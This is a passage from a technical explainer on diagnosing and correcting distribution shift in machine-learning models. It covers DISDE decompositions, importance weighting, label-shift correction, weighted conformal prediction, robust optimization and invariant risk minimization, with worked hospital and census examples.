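| Employment, West Virginia to Maryland, without education | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Employment, trained only on people up to age 25, used on all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Employment, trained on too many people up to age 25, used on all ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |
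| Satellite images, standard training | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| Satellite images, training that matches features | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |

In the Maryland experiment, the changed relation accounts for three quarters of the drop in accuracy, and its standard error is about one point. An analyst who did not know how the experiment was set up could take this as a reason to look for a missing variable. When the researchers added education and fitted a new model, still on West Virginia data alone, its accuracy in Maryland was 70%. This probably cost less than a new survey in Maryland would have.

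The method also correctly classified the shifts in the two experiments with too many young people as changes in the inputs. Young people's employment is easier to predict because most of them are still in school. In one experiment, the training data had no one over 25, and collecting data on older people raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. In the other, older people were only underrepresented, so reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

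Cai and colleagues suggest that reweighting the training data is more promising than collecting new data when harder but familiar cases account for a larger share of the drop in accuracy. But in the experiment where reweighting worked, unfamiliar cases still accounted for most of the drop. They also warn that the division between these two parts of the drop can be somewhat arbitrary. A direct check for missing groups, such as a count of training cases by age, is a better guide to whether reweighting can work.

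The satellite experiments used images from before 2013 for training and from 2016 onward for testing. The domain classifier compared the features that each network had learned rather than the raw images. With standard training, nearly all of the drop in accuracy came from changes in the features. The researchers then tried DANN, which trains a network so that its features look alike in training and deployment. This reduced the loss from changed features, but the relation between features and labels became much less stable, and accuracy on the new images did not improve. The experiment measured a problem that Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues described in theory, in which matching the features makes their relation to the labels differ between training and deployment.

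### How often the relation changes

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu and colleagues used DISDE to find out which kind of shift is most common in practice. They applied it to 169 pairs of training and deployment settings, drawn from five collections of census and traffic data, in which accuracy fell by more than eight points. Concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, was the main cause in 80% of the pairs by one count, and accounted for over half of the drop in 87% of them by another.

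The next table shows seven of their settings. The last column gives R², which measures how well a straight line predicts deployment accuracy from training accuracy across many versions of 22 algorithms. A value of 1 is a perfect fit.

| Prediction | Training and deployment settings | Accuracy lost, points | Share from changed relation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
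| Change of address | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severe road accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income above $50,000 | Mostly younger to mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

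The researchers created the last shift artificially because changes in the inputs rarely dominated in their natural examples. The only natural exception in the table is a change over time in one state. The earlier finding that more accurate models usually stay more accurate after a shift also needs qualifying. Based on the R² values in these settings, accuracy before the shift predicted accuracy after it fairly well when the inputs changed, but poorly when the relation changed.

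Liu and colleagues suggest that tabular data is vulnerable to changes in P(Y|X) because it leaves out many variables that affect the outcome. Two people with the same age, occupation and education may have different incomes because of local wages or politics, which a census record doesn't include. A photograph usually contains most of what a person needs to label it, so P(Y|X) changes little unless the labels are poor.

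This explanation is plausible, but the comparison with images rests on reasoning, not on a similar count of image datasets. The explanation also fits everyday objects better than medical images, because an X-ray may not settle whether a patient has pneumonia, and two hospitals may label similar X-rays differently. Most of the tabular pairs compare places and come from a few economic and traffic datasets. The figures also cover only pairs with large drops, so they do not show how often the relation changes in hospitals or banks, or for a model that stays in one place.

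### Finding the affected cases

An operator cannot tell from an attribution for the whole population which groups to examine. To find these groups, Liu and colleagues fit one model to the training data and another to the deployment data, weighting both toward the shared distribution. They then use a small decision tree to find groups in which the two models' predictions differ most. In a comparison of California and Puerto Rico, these were college graduates in fields such as management, business, law and education.

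The researchers added 250 labelled cases from Puerto Rico to the training data. Accuracy improved more when these cases came from the affected group than when they were chosen at random. The researchers also reasoned that many of these jobs depend on communication and that Puerto Ricans mostly speak Spanish, so they added a census variable for English proficiency. This reduced the drop in accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same variable made no significant difference for a model moved from California to South Dakota, where language was presumably not the problem.

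A loss in one group may also offset a gain in another, so that the average doesn't change. The method in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) first tests whether a change in the inputs, or in the relation between inputs and outcome, has caused a large loss in any subgroup. If so, it searches for a smaller set of variables whose shift could explain the loss. A subject expert sets the minimum subgroup size and the minimum loss worth reporting before the tests are run, which reduces the temptation to keep searching until a result appears.

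### What an attribution leaves open

The size of each part depends on the mix of patients used for the comparison. At hospital D, home visits raise the error rate of A's rule by 30 points among frequent patients. This adds 3 points to the overall error rate with A's mix of patients, 5 with the shared mix and 9 with D's. All three figures are correct, but they measure the effect on different groups of patients. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* starts from a two-part version that uses the deployment mix, which would attribute 7.5 points at D to the inputs and 9 to the relation. Cai and colleagues report that other choices of shared distribution did not change their conclusions much, so the choice probably has little effect on which cause is identified as the main one, but it can still change the exact percentages.

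The diagnosis can depend on which inputs are recorded. In the earlier example, the risk of return rises from 18% to 34% because more patients live alone. DISDE attributes the resulting rise in error to a changed relation between inputs and outcome if the records omit whether patients live alone, and to a change in the inputs if they include it. A large figure for the changed relation therefore does not mean that any cause works differently than before.

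Retraining may not help even when DISDE attributes a loss in accuracy to a changed relation. In this example, DISDE attributes the full 16-point rise in the error rate to the changed relation, but retraining on the same inputs would recover none of it, because the example has no distribution error under zero-one loss. DISDE divides the performance drop, not the distribution error, so the operator still needs a reference model trained on deployment data, or at least a small trial, to estimate what retraining would gain.

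DISDE also does not identify the cause of a loss in accuracy. Home visits, a new definition of readmission and a fault in the outcome records could each produce the same figure. To find the cause, the operator has to ask staff what happened and then test the answer, as Nestor and colleagues did when they regrouped the codes. Even a successful repair can mislead the operator about the cause if it changes several things at once, as version 2 of the sepsis model did.

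Methods that work by elimination need particular care. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) describes one for credit models that starts from a fall in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, here the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of borrowers who default and those who repay. The analyst checks whether a change in the composition of borrowers explains the fall, then whether covariate shift does, and attributes the rest to model degradation. The remainder could also come from a new definition of default, a data fault or an error in the earlier steps, so it is better to treat it as unexplained until someone finds a specific cause.

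DISDE compares only two distributions at a time, and it fails if they have no inputs in common. It needs a loss that is an average over cases, so it does not apply directly to ROC-AUC or to the accuracy of the worst group. A poor domain classifier gives poor weights, which make the estimated parts wrong even with plenty of data.

### Choosing a remedy

If the relation between the inputs and the outcome has changed, even a few deployment labels can help. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, studied 7,650 cases of moving a model from one American state to another. They used a language model to turn each census record into a list of numbers, trained a small neural network on these lists, and then adjusted the network with 32 labelled cases from the new state. For predicting public health insurance, the adjustment improved performance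 by 1.2 points on average over all pairs of states, and by 5.4 points in the 500 worst pairs. The gains were larger where the relation had changed more.

The table below lists, for each diagnosis, a check that could disprove it and a first remedy. The checks come before the remedies because several causes can produce the same symptoms.

| Diagnosis | Check | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The old and new scores measure different things | Recompute both with the same outcome definition, type of case and method of counting | Correct the comparison and leave the model alone for now |
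| The inputs are recorded differently | Compare codes, units and missing values before and after the drop | Translate or recalibrate the inputs |
| Familiar but harder cases are more common | See whether a reference model trained on deployment data does better | Reweight the training data if it does; otherwise add informative inputs or accept the higher error |
| Deployment contains unfamiliar cases | Count similar cases in the training data | Collect labels for these cases and have people decide them in the meantime |
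| Only the outcome frequencies have changed | Repeat the decomposition with the outcome in place of the inputs | Adjust the predicted probabilities to the new frequencies |
| A variable is missing from the records | Add it for a sample of cases and see whether the changed-relation part shrinks | Record the variable and retrain |
| A policy, treatment or behavior has changed the outcomes | Ask staff what changed, and label cases from the affected group | Retrain or adjust the model with deployment labels, starting with that group |
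| The model relies on signs of where the data came from | See whether a classifier can identify the source, and test the model on a source left out of training | Remove the signs if possible, or retrain on sources where they do not predict the outcome |

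## Correcting for a change in inputs or class frequencies

If only the mix of inputs or only the class frequencies have changed, an engineer can correct a model using labelled training data and unlabelled deployment data. For a change in inputs, the engineer weights some training cases more than others. For a change in class frequencies, adjusting the model's output probabilities is usually enough.

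### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, a predictor's expected loss on cases with input x is the same in training and deployment, because P(Y|X) has not changed. Let r(x) be this loss. The deployment risk is the average of r(x) over the deployment inputs, and multiplying and dividing by P(x) turns it into an average over the training inputs:

R_Q(f) = Σ Q(x) r(x) = Σ P(x) [Q(x) / P(x)] r(x) = E_P[w(X) × loss(Y, f(X))]

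The importance weight is w(x) = Q(x)/P(x). Multiplying each held-out loss by its weight and averaging the results estimates the deployment risk. Hospital C, for example, has sicker patients than hospital A but the same return rate within each of three patient groups. The weights for these groups are 0.5, 1.33 and 3, so the weighted error rate of A's rule is 0.6 × 0.5 × 10% + 0.3 × 1.33 × 25% + 0.1 × 3 × 40% = 25%. This is the rule's actual error rate at C, and A can calculate it without any outcomes from C.

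Engineers rarely know P(x) and Q(x), but they can estimate the ratio with a classifier that separates old inputs from new ones. The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 4* (2024) gives the procedure:

1. Mix equal numbers of training and deployment inputs, and train a classifier to estimate π(x), the probability that x came from deployment.
2. By Bayes' rule, π(x) = Q(x) / (P(x) + Q(x)), so compute w(x) = π(x) / (1 − π(x)). An input with an 80% probability of being new has a weight of 4.
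3. Fit the predictor again, multiplying each training case's loss by its weight.

If the two samples differ in size, every weight changes by the same factor, which does not affect the choice of predictor.

Suppose that Y = x² and an engineer fits a straight line to it, with x equal to 0, 1 or 2.

| x | Y | P(x) | Q(x) | π(x) | Weight | Unweighted line | Weighted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
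| 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.22 | −0.21 | −0.95 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 4.5 | 3.05 | 3.79 |

The unweighted line fits worst at x = 2, which is rare in training but common in deployment, so its mean squared error rises from 0.19 in training to 0.49 in deployment. Weighting lowers the deployment error to 0.19 but raises the error on the training mix of inputs to 0.49. No straight line fits all three points, so weighting only changes where the line fits well.

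### The price of weighting

Unequal weights make an estimate depend on fewer cases. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

In the example, the average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is 2.5, so the effective sample size is 1/2.5 = 40% of the actual size. A thousand weighted training cases give about as much information as 400 unweighted ones, because the roughly 100 cases at x = 2 have 45% of the total weight.

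Whether weighting is worth the added sampling error depends on how badly the model fits. If the true relation were a straight line, the unweighted fit would already be right on average, and weights would only make it noisier. With 100 training cases and random variation in Y with a variance of 1, sampling error would add about 0.03 to the deployment risk without weights and 0.05 with them. When the true relation is x², weighting also makes the fit noisier, but it removes 0.30 of error.

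A compromise is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of ½, the deployment error in the example is 0.25 and the effective sample is 76%. Engineers often choose the power by cross-validation with weighted losses. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) argues that using a single power ignores the uncertainty about how much correction is right.

Weighting for inputs that are unrelated to the outcome can be particularly damaging. Suppose 10% of training patients and 90% of deployment patients filled in an electronic form instead of a paper one. Training patients who used the electronic form get a weight of 9 and the others get 0.11. This cuts the effective sample size to 12% of the actual size, although the form does not affect anyone's health. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) reports that, in its model, ignoring a relevant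 shift leaves a bias and weighting for an irrelevant one raises the risk.

In practice, weighting can make predictions worse. *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning* (2025) predicted students' mathematics scores in a population whose true scores were available for checking. It tried weights based on all the inputs, on all but two that identified the population without predicting the score, and on only the most predictive inputs. It also tried trimming extreme weights. Under this moderate shift, the added variance outweighed the reduction in bias, particularly for flexible models.

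### Flexible models and missing inputs

A curve that passes through all three points in the example has no error at any of them, so weighting the errors changes nothing. Large neural networks often present a similar problem because they can classify every training case correctly.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, with up to 256 times as much weight on one class as on the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear effect on that number. The same happened when 5% of the training labels were wrong.

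The likely reason is that a network that classifies every training case correctly can still reduce its loss by becoming more confident. Its decision boundary then tends toward the one farthest from the nearest cases of each class, which depends on where the cases are, not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of this process.

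Weights can still matter if training is short. In Byrd and Lipton's experiment with the language model BERT, the most heavily weighted versions took over 100 passes through the training data to settle, while engineers usually fine-tune this model for three or four. A penalty on large parameters (L2 regularization) also preserved some of the weights' effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. With early stopping or a penalty, however, the strength of the correction depends on the stopping time or the penalty as well as the weights. Removing training examples from one class did change the networks' predictions, so this may be a better option when data is plentiful. Weighted held-out losses remain useful for estimating the deployment risk of any model, however flexible.

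Weighting fails at inputs where P has no data, whatever kind of model is used. If deployment also includes x = 3, no weighting of the training cases can represent it. The true outcome there is 9, but the unweighted line predicts 4.7 and the weighted line 6.2. A classifier that separates old from new inputs will give such cases a π(x) close to 1, which is a warning to collect labels for them.

### Correcting probabilities for new class frequencies

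Under label shift, P(X|Y) stays the same, so each input is as strong a piece of evidence as before. Bayes' rule for two classes states this in terms of odds:

P(Y = 1|x) / P(Y = 0|x) = [P(x|Y = 1) / P(x|Y = 0)] × [P(Y = 1) / P(Y = 0)]

The first ratio on the right is the evidence from x, which does not change. Only the second ratio does, so

new odds = old odds × (new class odds / old class odds).

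Suppose half of the training patients have a disease but only 10% of deployment patients do. The odds of disease fall from 1 to 1/9. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9, which become 9 × 1/9 = 1, so the corrected probability is 0.5. The correction needs no retraining and doesn't change how patients are ranked. If staff act on probabilities above 0.5, correcting the scores has the same effect as raising the cutoff on the old scores from 0.5 to 0.9.

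### Estimating the new frequencies

Counting positive predictions gives the wrong prevalence because some of them are false. Let s be the model's sensitivity, the share of sick patients it flags, and c its specificity, the share of healthy patients it does not flag. Both stay the same under label shift. If v is the new prevalence, the rate of positive predictions is

s × v + (1 − c) × (1 − v).

With s = c = 0.9 and a positive rate of 18%, this gives 0.18 = 0.1 + 0.8v, so v = 10%. Epidemiologists were already using this kind of correction for screening tests in 1966.

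*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) extends the method to any number of classes. It uses held-out training cases to measure how often cases of each class receive each prediction, then solves for the class frequencies that would produce the mix of predictions seen in deployment. This works even if the model is biased or badly calibrated, but the model's predictions must differ enough between classes, and the training data must include every class found in deployment.

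A weak model makes the prevalence estimate imprecise. With 1,000 deployment cases and a true prevalence of 10%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points if sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, but nearly 8 points if both are 0.6. Any error in the measured sensitivity and specificity adds to this uncertainty.

### Expectation-maximization and calibration

The main alternative uses the model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no predictions. Expectation-maximization (EM) starts from the training prevalence and repeats two steps:

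1. Correct every deployment case's probability, using the current estimate of the prevalence.
2. Take the average of the corrected probabilities as the new estimate.

Suppose the model above gives flagged patients a probability of 0.9 and all others 0.1, which is calibrated for a prevalence of 50%. If it flags 18% of deployment patients, the successive estimates of prevalence are 24%, 16%, 13% and 12%, approaching the true value of 10%.

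EM relies on the model's probabilities being right. If an overconfident model made the same predictions but with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, EM would estimate a prevalence of 17%. The method based on sensitivity and specificity would still give 10%, because it uses measured error rates.

The same pattern appears in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026), which changed the class frequencies in the image collection CIFAR-10 and estimated the ratios between new and old frequencies. The table gives the squared error of these estimates, multiplied by 1,000, with 2,500 labelled images for calibration and for measuring error rates. Calibration here means bias-corrected temperature scaling, which rescales the model's confidence and adds a separate adjustment for each class.

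| Method | Severe shift, uncalibrated | Severe shift, calibrated | Moderate shift, uncalibrated | Moderate shift, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured error rates | 5.3 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| EM | 14.1 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 12.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 0.6 |

One method first counts how many of the most confident predictions fall in each class, then corrects the remaining predictions one at a time, updating the class frequencies as it goes.

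Better estimates of the frequencies did not reliably produce a better classifier. Under severe shift, correcting the probabilities raised accuracy slightly but considerably lowered recall averaged over the classes. Under milder shift, it made no significant difference to accuracy. The fall in recall is partly due to the choice of loss, although Zhang and colleagues regard it as a weakness of current corrections. A corrected model predicts rare classes less often, which reduces the total number of mistakes but misses more of the rare cases. An operator who cares most about rare cases should assign a higher loss to missing them and apply that loss to the corrected probabilities.

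*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) compared corrections on five text datasets. One of the models tested was Jev, a commercial model that gives probabilities for options supplied by the user. On a dataset of hateful and offensive posts with shifted class frequencies, the average gap between Jev's confidence and its accuracy was 27.1 percentage points. EM alone reduced this to 25.4 points, while calibrating on labelled data before applying EM reduced it to 7.1. EM also helped on financial news, but had no significant effect on the other three datasets.

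Jev has no training prevalence for these tasks, so Iqbal and colleagues started EM from its average output on unshifted data. Starting from the true class frequencies instead made calibration worse than no correction on both the hate-speech and financial datasets, for every model they had not trained on the task. Bias in the models' average outputs helps explain this. Jev and two similar models gave hate speech an average probability of 44% to 58%, when its true share was 31%, and EM that starts from 31% treats this gap as a change in the data.

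Both evaluations created the shift by resampling test cases, which kept P(X|Y) fixed. Results are likely to be worse in deployments where the cases within each class also change.

### Weighted prediction intervals

Importance weights can also correct prediction intervals. In split conformal prediction, the engineer measures a fitted model's absolute errors on separate calibration cases. A 90% interval extends above and below each new prediction by roughly the 90th percentile of these errors. If the calibration and deployment cases come from the same distribution, the intervals contain at least 90% of outcomes on average, whatever the model.

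Under covariate shift, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, replace the ordinary percentile with a weighted one. For a new input x, the error on calibration case i has the share

w(x_i) / (Σ w(x_j) + w(x)).

The remaining weight, which belongs to the new case, is assigned to an infinitely large error. The guarantee holds again if the weights are correct and Q's inputs lie within the support of P.

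The unweighted line in the earlier example has absolute errors of 0.21, 0.42 and 0.95 at the three values of x. With many calibration cases, the ordinary 80% interval is ±0.42, which contains 90% of outcomes in training but only 55% in deployment. The weighted interval is ±0.95 and contains all outcomes. With only 20 calibration cases, whose weights total 20, a new case at x = 2 has a 4.5 / 24.5 = 18% share of the weight, so its 80% interval is finite but its 90% interval is infinitely wide. An infinite interval is useless for a decision, but it correctly shows that there are too few similar cases.

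Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with five inputs and an artificial shift. Ordinary 90% intervals contained an average of 82.2% of outcomes in the shifted data. Weighted intervals contained 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with weights from a classifier. Coverage varied more between random splits of the data than without a shift because the effective sample was smaller. Weighting did little harm when there was no shift. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) also found, in simulations with 5 to 20 inputs, that weighting restored coverage after the spread of the inputs changed by 20%.

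According to *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026), weighted conformal prediction can fail dramatically under fairly mild conditions, namely when the true weights have no upper limit or engineers must estimate them. The paper proposes capping the weights and aiming for slightly higher coverage than the user needs.

Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, studies how far the coverage of one set of intervals can differ from its target. If the average squared weight is finite, the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of calibration cases. If it is infinite, the error shrinks more slowly. The average squared weight also determines the effective sample size, so an operator should calculate it before relying on weighted intervals or a weighted model.

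For label shift, the weights are instead ratios of class frequencies. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the weights for both cases.

### Checking the assumption

Tasche warns in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) that corrections for covariate shift and label shift tend to give noticeably different results. At the flu clinic, where temperature readings alone could not show why fevers had risen, the label-shift correction would put a feverish patient's chance of flu at 63%, which is three times the true chance if another virus is the real cause.

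Additional inputs can sometimes expose a wrong assumption. Lipton and colleagues suggest weighting the training cases by the estimated class ratios and checking whether their inputs then resemble the deployment inputs. Suppose that 70% of flu patients and 30% of the others have a cough. If flu had risen from 10% to 30% of patients, the share with a cough would have risen from 34% to 42%. If it is still 34%, an increase in flu alone cannot explain the fevers. An estimated prevalence below zero also suggests that an assumption is wrong, unless chance could explain it.

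A few outcomes provide a more direct test. In the example where prevalence fell from 50% to 10%, about half of the patients with a score of 0.9 would have the disease under label shift, compared with about 90% under covariate shift. Labels for 20 such patients would usually be enough to distinguish the two kinds of shift. Neither assumption may hold, however, so the operator should also use a random sample to check that the weighted risk estimate is right, or that sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

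Neither correction repairs a concept shift like the home visits at hospital B. The inputs are the same as at A, so every importance weight is 1 and the weighted error rate is still 17.5%, when the true rate is 20.5%. If B's staff know that the overall return rate has fallen from 19.5% to 16.5% and apply the label-shift correction, the results are as follows:

| Admissions in the past year | A's prediction | After correction | True rate at B |
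|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 8% | 10% |
| One or two | 25% | 21% | 25% |
| Three or more | 60% | 55% | 30% |

The correction spoils the predictions for the 90% of patients for whom they were right, and barely improves the rest.

Correcting for a shift that has not happened can also make predictions worse. If the prevalence is still 50% and the operator estimates it from 100 cases with the model above, the standard error is about six percentage points. An estimate of 60% would not be unusual, and it would raise a score of 0.5 to 0.6 even though the prevalence had not changed. Lipton and colleagues therefore recommend correcting a model only after a test indicates that a shift is likely.

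## Training for changes not yet seen

The corrections for covariate shift and label shift use inputs from deployment, which are often unavailable because the next hospital has not bought the model yet or the change has not happened. The developer can then only choose how to train on existing data. Three strategies are to minimize the worst risk over a set of possible distributions, to keep only the relations that hold in every known environment, and to train on broader data.

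### Preparing for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimization replaces the single distribution P with a set of distributions and looks for the predictor whose highest risk over that set is as low as possible:

minimize over f: max over Q in the set of R_Q(f)

In the group version, the set consists of known groups or environments. Suppose a developer has equal numbers of records from hospitals A and B, and the model cannot see which hospital a patient is in. Patients with three or more admissions return 60% of the time at A and 30% at B. Under squared loss, a model trained in the ordinary way on the pooled records predicts 45% for these patients, which gives a risk of 0.2625 at A and 0.2325 at B. Predicting 50% gives a risk of 0.25 at both, and any other prediction raises the risk at one or both hospitals. A typical algorithm reaches 50% by repeatedly giving more weight to the group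 with the higher loss, until A's records count twice as much as B's.

Hospital A gets the extra weight only because its outcomes are harder to predict. If the developer first subtracts each hospital's unavoidable error (0.24 at A and 0.21 at B), the best prediction is 45% again. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) recommends subtracting such baselines to stop noisy environments from dominating.

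The set can instead contain every distribution close to P. Suppose no kind of case can become more than twice as common. The worst distribution in the set is then the half of the training distribution with the highest loss. A's zero-one rule is wrong for 17.5% of patients, so its worst-case error rate is 35%. This figure is very pessimistic, because it assumes a shift toward exactly the patients the rule gets wrong. Allowing all such shifts also gives no reason to choose a different rule, since the worst case doubles the error rate of every rule that is wrong less than half the time. The result depends heavily on which changes the developer allows. If only the mix of the three admission groups can change, the worst-case error rate is 25%.

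Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, the solution to the group version of robust training is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks. Robust training therefore prepares a model for new mixtures of the known environments, but not for an environment outside their range.

### Keeping only stable relations

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is meant for environments outside that range. Arjovsky and colleagues demonstrate it on Colored MNIST, a version of the handwritten digits that resembles the earlier two-feature example. They label digits up to 4 as 0 and the rest as 1, then flip a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit predicts the label 75% of the time. They then color each image red or green. The color matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment.

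A rule that follows color is right for 85% of the training images and 10% of the test images, while a rule that follows the digit is right for 75% of both. Robust training would still produce the color rule, because that rule is right 80% of the time even in its worst training environment.

IRM splits the predictor into a representation Φ, which transforms the input, and a classifier w that uses the result:

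minimize Σ R_e(w∘Φ) over the training environments e, subject to w being the best classifier for Φ in each of them

Color fails this condition. A red image has label 1 with a probability of 80% in one environment and 90% in the other, so no single probability is best for both. The digit meets the condition because it predicts the label correctly with a probability of 75% in every environment. A predictor that ignores the image would also meet it, but at a higher risk.

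The exact problem is hard to solve, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a penalty:

minimize Σ [ R_e(f) + λ × (slope of R_e(s × f) at s = 1)² ]

Here f outputs log-odds, and s makes its answers more or less confident. The slope is zero if changing s would not reduce the loss in that environment. A color rule with 85% confidence is overconfident in one environment and underconfident in the other. Under logarithmic loss its slopes are 0.087 and −0.087, for a total squared slope of 0.015. The digit rule has no penalty, but its total loss is 0.28 higher, so it beats this color rule only if λ is above about 19.

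| Model | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on gray images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule based on the digit | 75% | 75% |

IRM lowers training accuracy by 17 points and raises test accuracy by 50. Removing the color works even better, so a developer who already knows which feature is unstable doesn't need IRM.

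### Why stability in training may not last

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyze a model in which the stable features have the same relation to the label in every environment, the unstable ones do not, and the input combines both. They show that if the combination is linear and data are unlimited, IRM finds the best stable predictor when there are more training environments than unstable features. If there are not, its solution also relies on unstable features. Colored MNIST has two training environments and one unstable feature.

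For example, suppose that in positive cases feature B averages 3 at one hospital and 1 at another, while feature C averages 1 at the first and 3 at the second. In negative cases the averages have the opposite sign, and the random variation is the same throughout. Neither feature is stable, but B + C averages 4 in positive cases at both hospitals, so a rule based on the sum passes the test. The rule would fail if the training data included a third hospital where both features average 1, because the sum there averages 2. Without that hospital, IRM would select a rule that uses the sum over one that does not, since the sum lowers the training risk. If both features' relations to the outcome then reversed in deployment, the sum would indicate the wrong outcome.

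The non-linear case, which includes most work with images, is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only stable features on inputs typical of the training environments, and all features elsewhere. Its IRM penalty is so small that it could take exponentially many examples to tell it from a truly stable predictor. In a sufficiently different environment, it behaves like an ordinarily trained model on almost every input, and its accuracy is close to zero if the unstable relations reverse. Training environments that roughly cover the possible ones can rule this out, but ordinary training should then do just as well. IRM's objective permits such a predictor, but the construction doesn't show that training will usually find it.

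Experiments on Colored MNIST also suggest that coverage matters. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a fourth environment to the usual three. Accuracy in the worst environment remained far below the median when color had its usual relation to the label in the new environment, but the gap became much smaller for the standard methods tested when that relation was reversed. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found that the practical penalty can also fail on variants of the dataset, most clearly when color is the stable feature and the digit is not.

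### Comparisons with ordinary training

In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ordinary training with eight specialized methods on DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets with several environments each. They hid one environment at a time, trained on the others, and repeated the whole study three times, for 45,900 networks in all. The table shows average accuracy on the hidden environments. CORAL, which had the highest average, makes the mean and covariance of a network's features match across environments.

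| Method | All datasets, settings chosen on training environments | All datasets, settings chosen on the hidden environment | Colored MNIST, training environments | Colored MNIST, hidden environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 68.9% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 69.2% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
| Group robust optimization | 65.5% | 68.4% | 52.0% | 61.2% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 69.1% | 51.7% | 57.6% |

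When settings were chosen with data from the training environments, no method beat ordinary training by a significant margin. IRM had a large advantage on Colored MNIST, but only when the researchers chose its settings with data from the hidden environment, which a developer doesn't have in practice. Models that use color score well on held-out images from the training environments, so choosing settings on those images favors a weak penalty.

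Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that ordinary training did so well because they used a larger network, tuned it carefully and added data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the images. They see augmentation as a way to remove features. For example, a network that sees each digit in random colors cannot use color to predict the label. They left augmentation out on Colored MNIST, where it would have removed the color cue that methods are supposed to learn to ignore.

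Gardner and colleagues later found much the same for tabular data in 2023, and Yu and colleagues concluded in 2024 that no method had brought large improvements across different kinds of shift. In the 2026 tests by Loza and colleagues, one family of pretrained tabular models generally scored highest both before and after the shift.

### Should a model use only causes?

IRM comes from a more general argument for predicting an outcome from its causes. Suppose the records include every direct cause of Y, and a shift can change any of the inputs but not the way the causes produce Y. Then P(Y | causes) stays the same, and the best predictor based on the causes, f_c, has the lowest worst-case risk:

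max over such shifts of R_Q(f_c) ≤ max over such shifts of R_Q(f), for any predictor f

An example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows why. Let X₁ be a cause of Y and X₂ a symptom:

Y = X₁ + noise with variance 10

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

If X₁ also has a variance of 10, the best predictor for these data is 0.09 X₁ + 0.91 X₂, with a mean squared error of 0.9, compared with 10 for X₁ alone. Now suppose a new instrument adds a constant to every reading of the symptom.

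| Constant added to X₂ | Error using cause and symptom | Error using cause only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 3.3 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 84 | 10 |

If the instrument adds a constant to its readings, the error of the predictor that uses only the cause stays the same, while the error of the predictor that also uses the symptom can grow without limit. But when nothing changes, leaving out the symptom makes the error eleven times as large. Leaving it out reduces the error only if the instrument adds more than 3.3.

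*Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) reports a similar tradeoff in a hypothetical example about lung cancer risk. A model without causal constraints had lower error than one with them on data like the training data, but higher error when the relations among the inputs changed.

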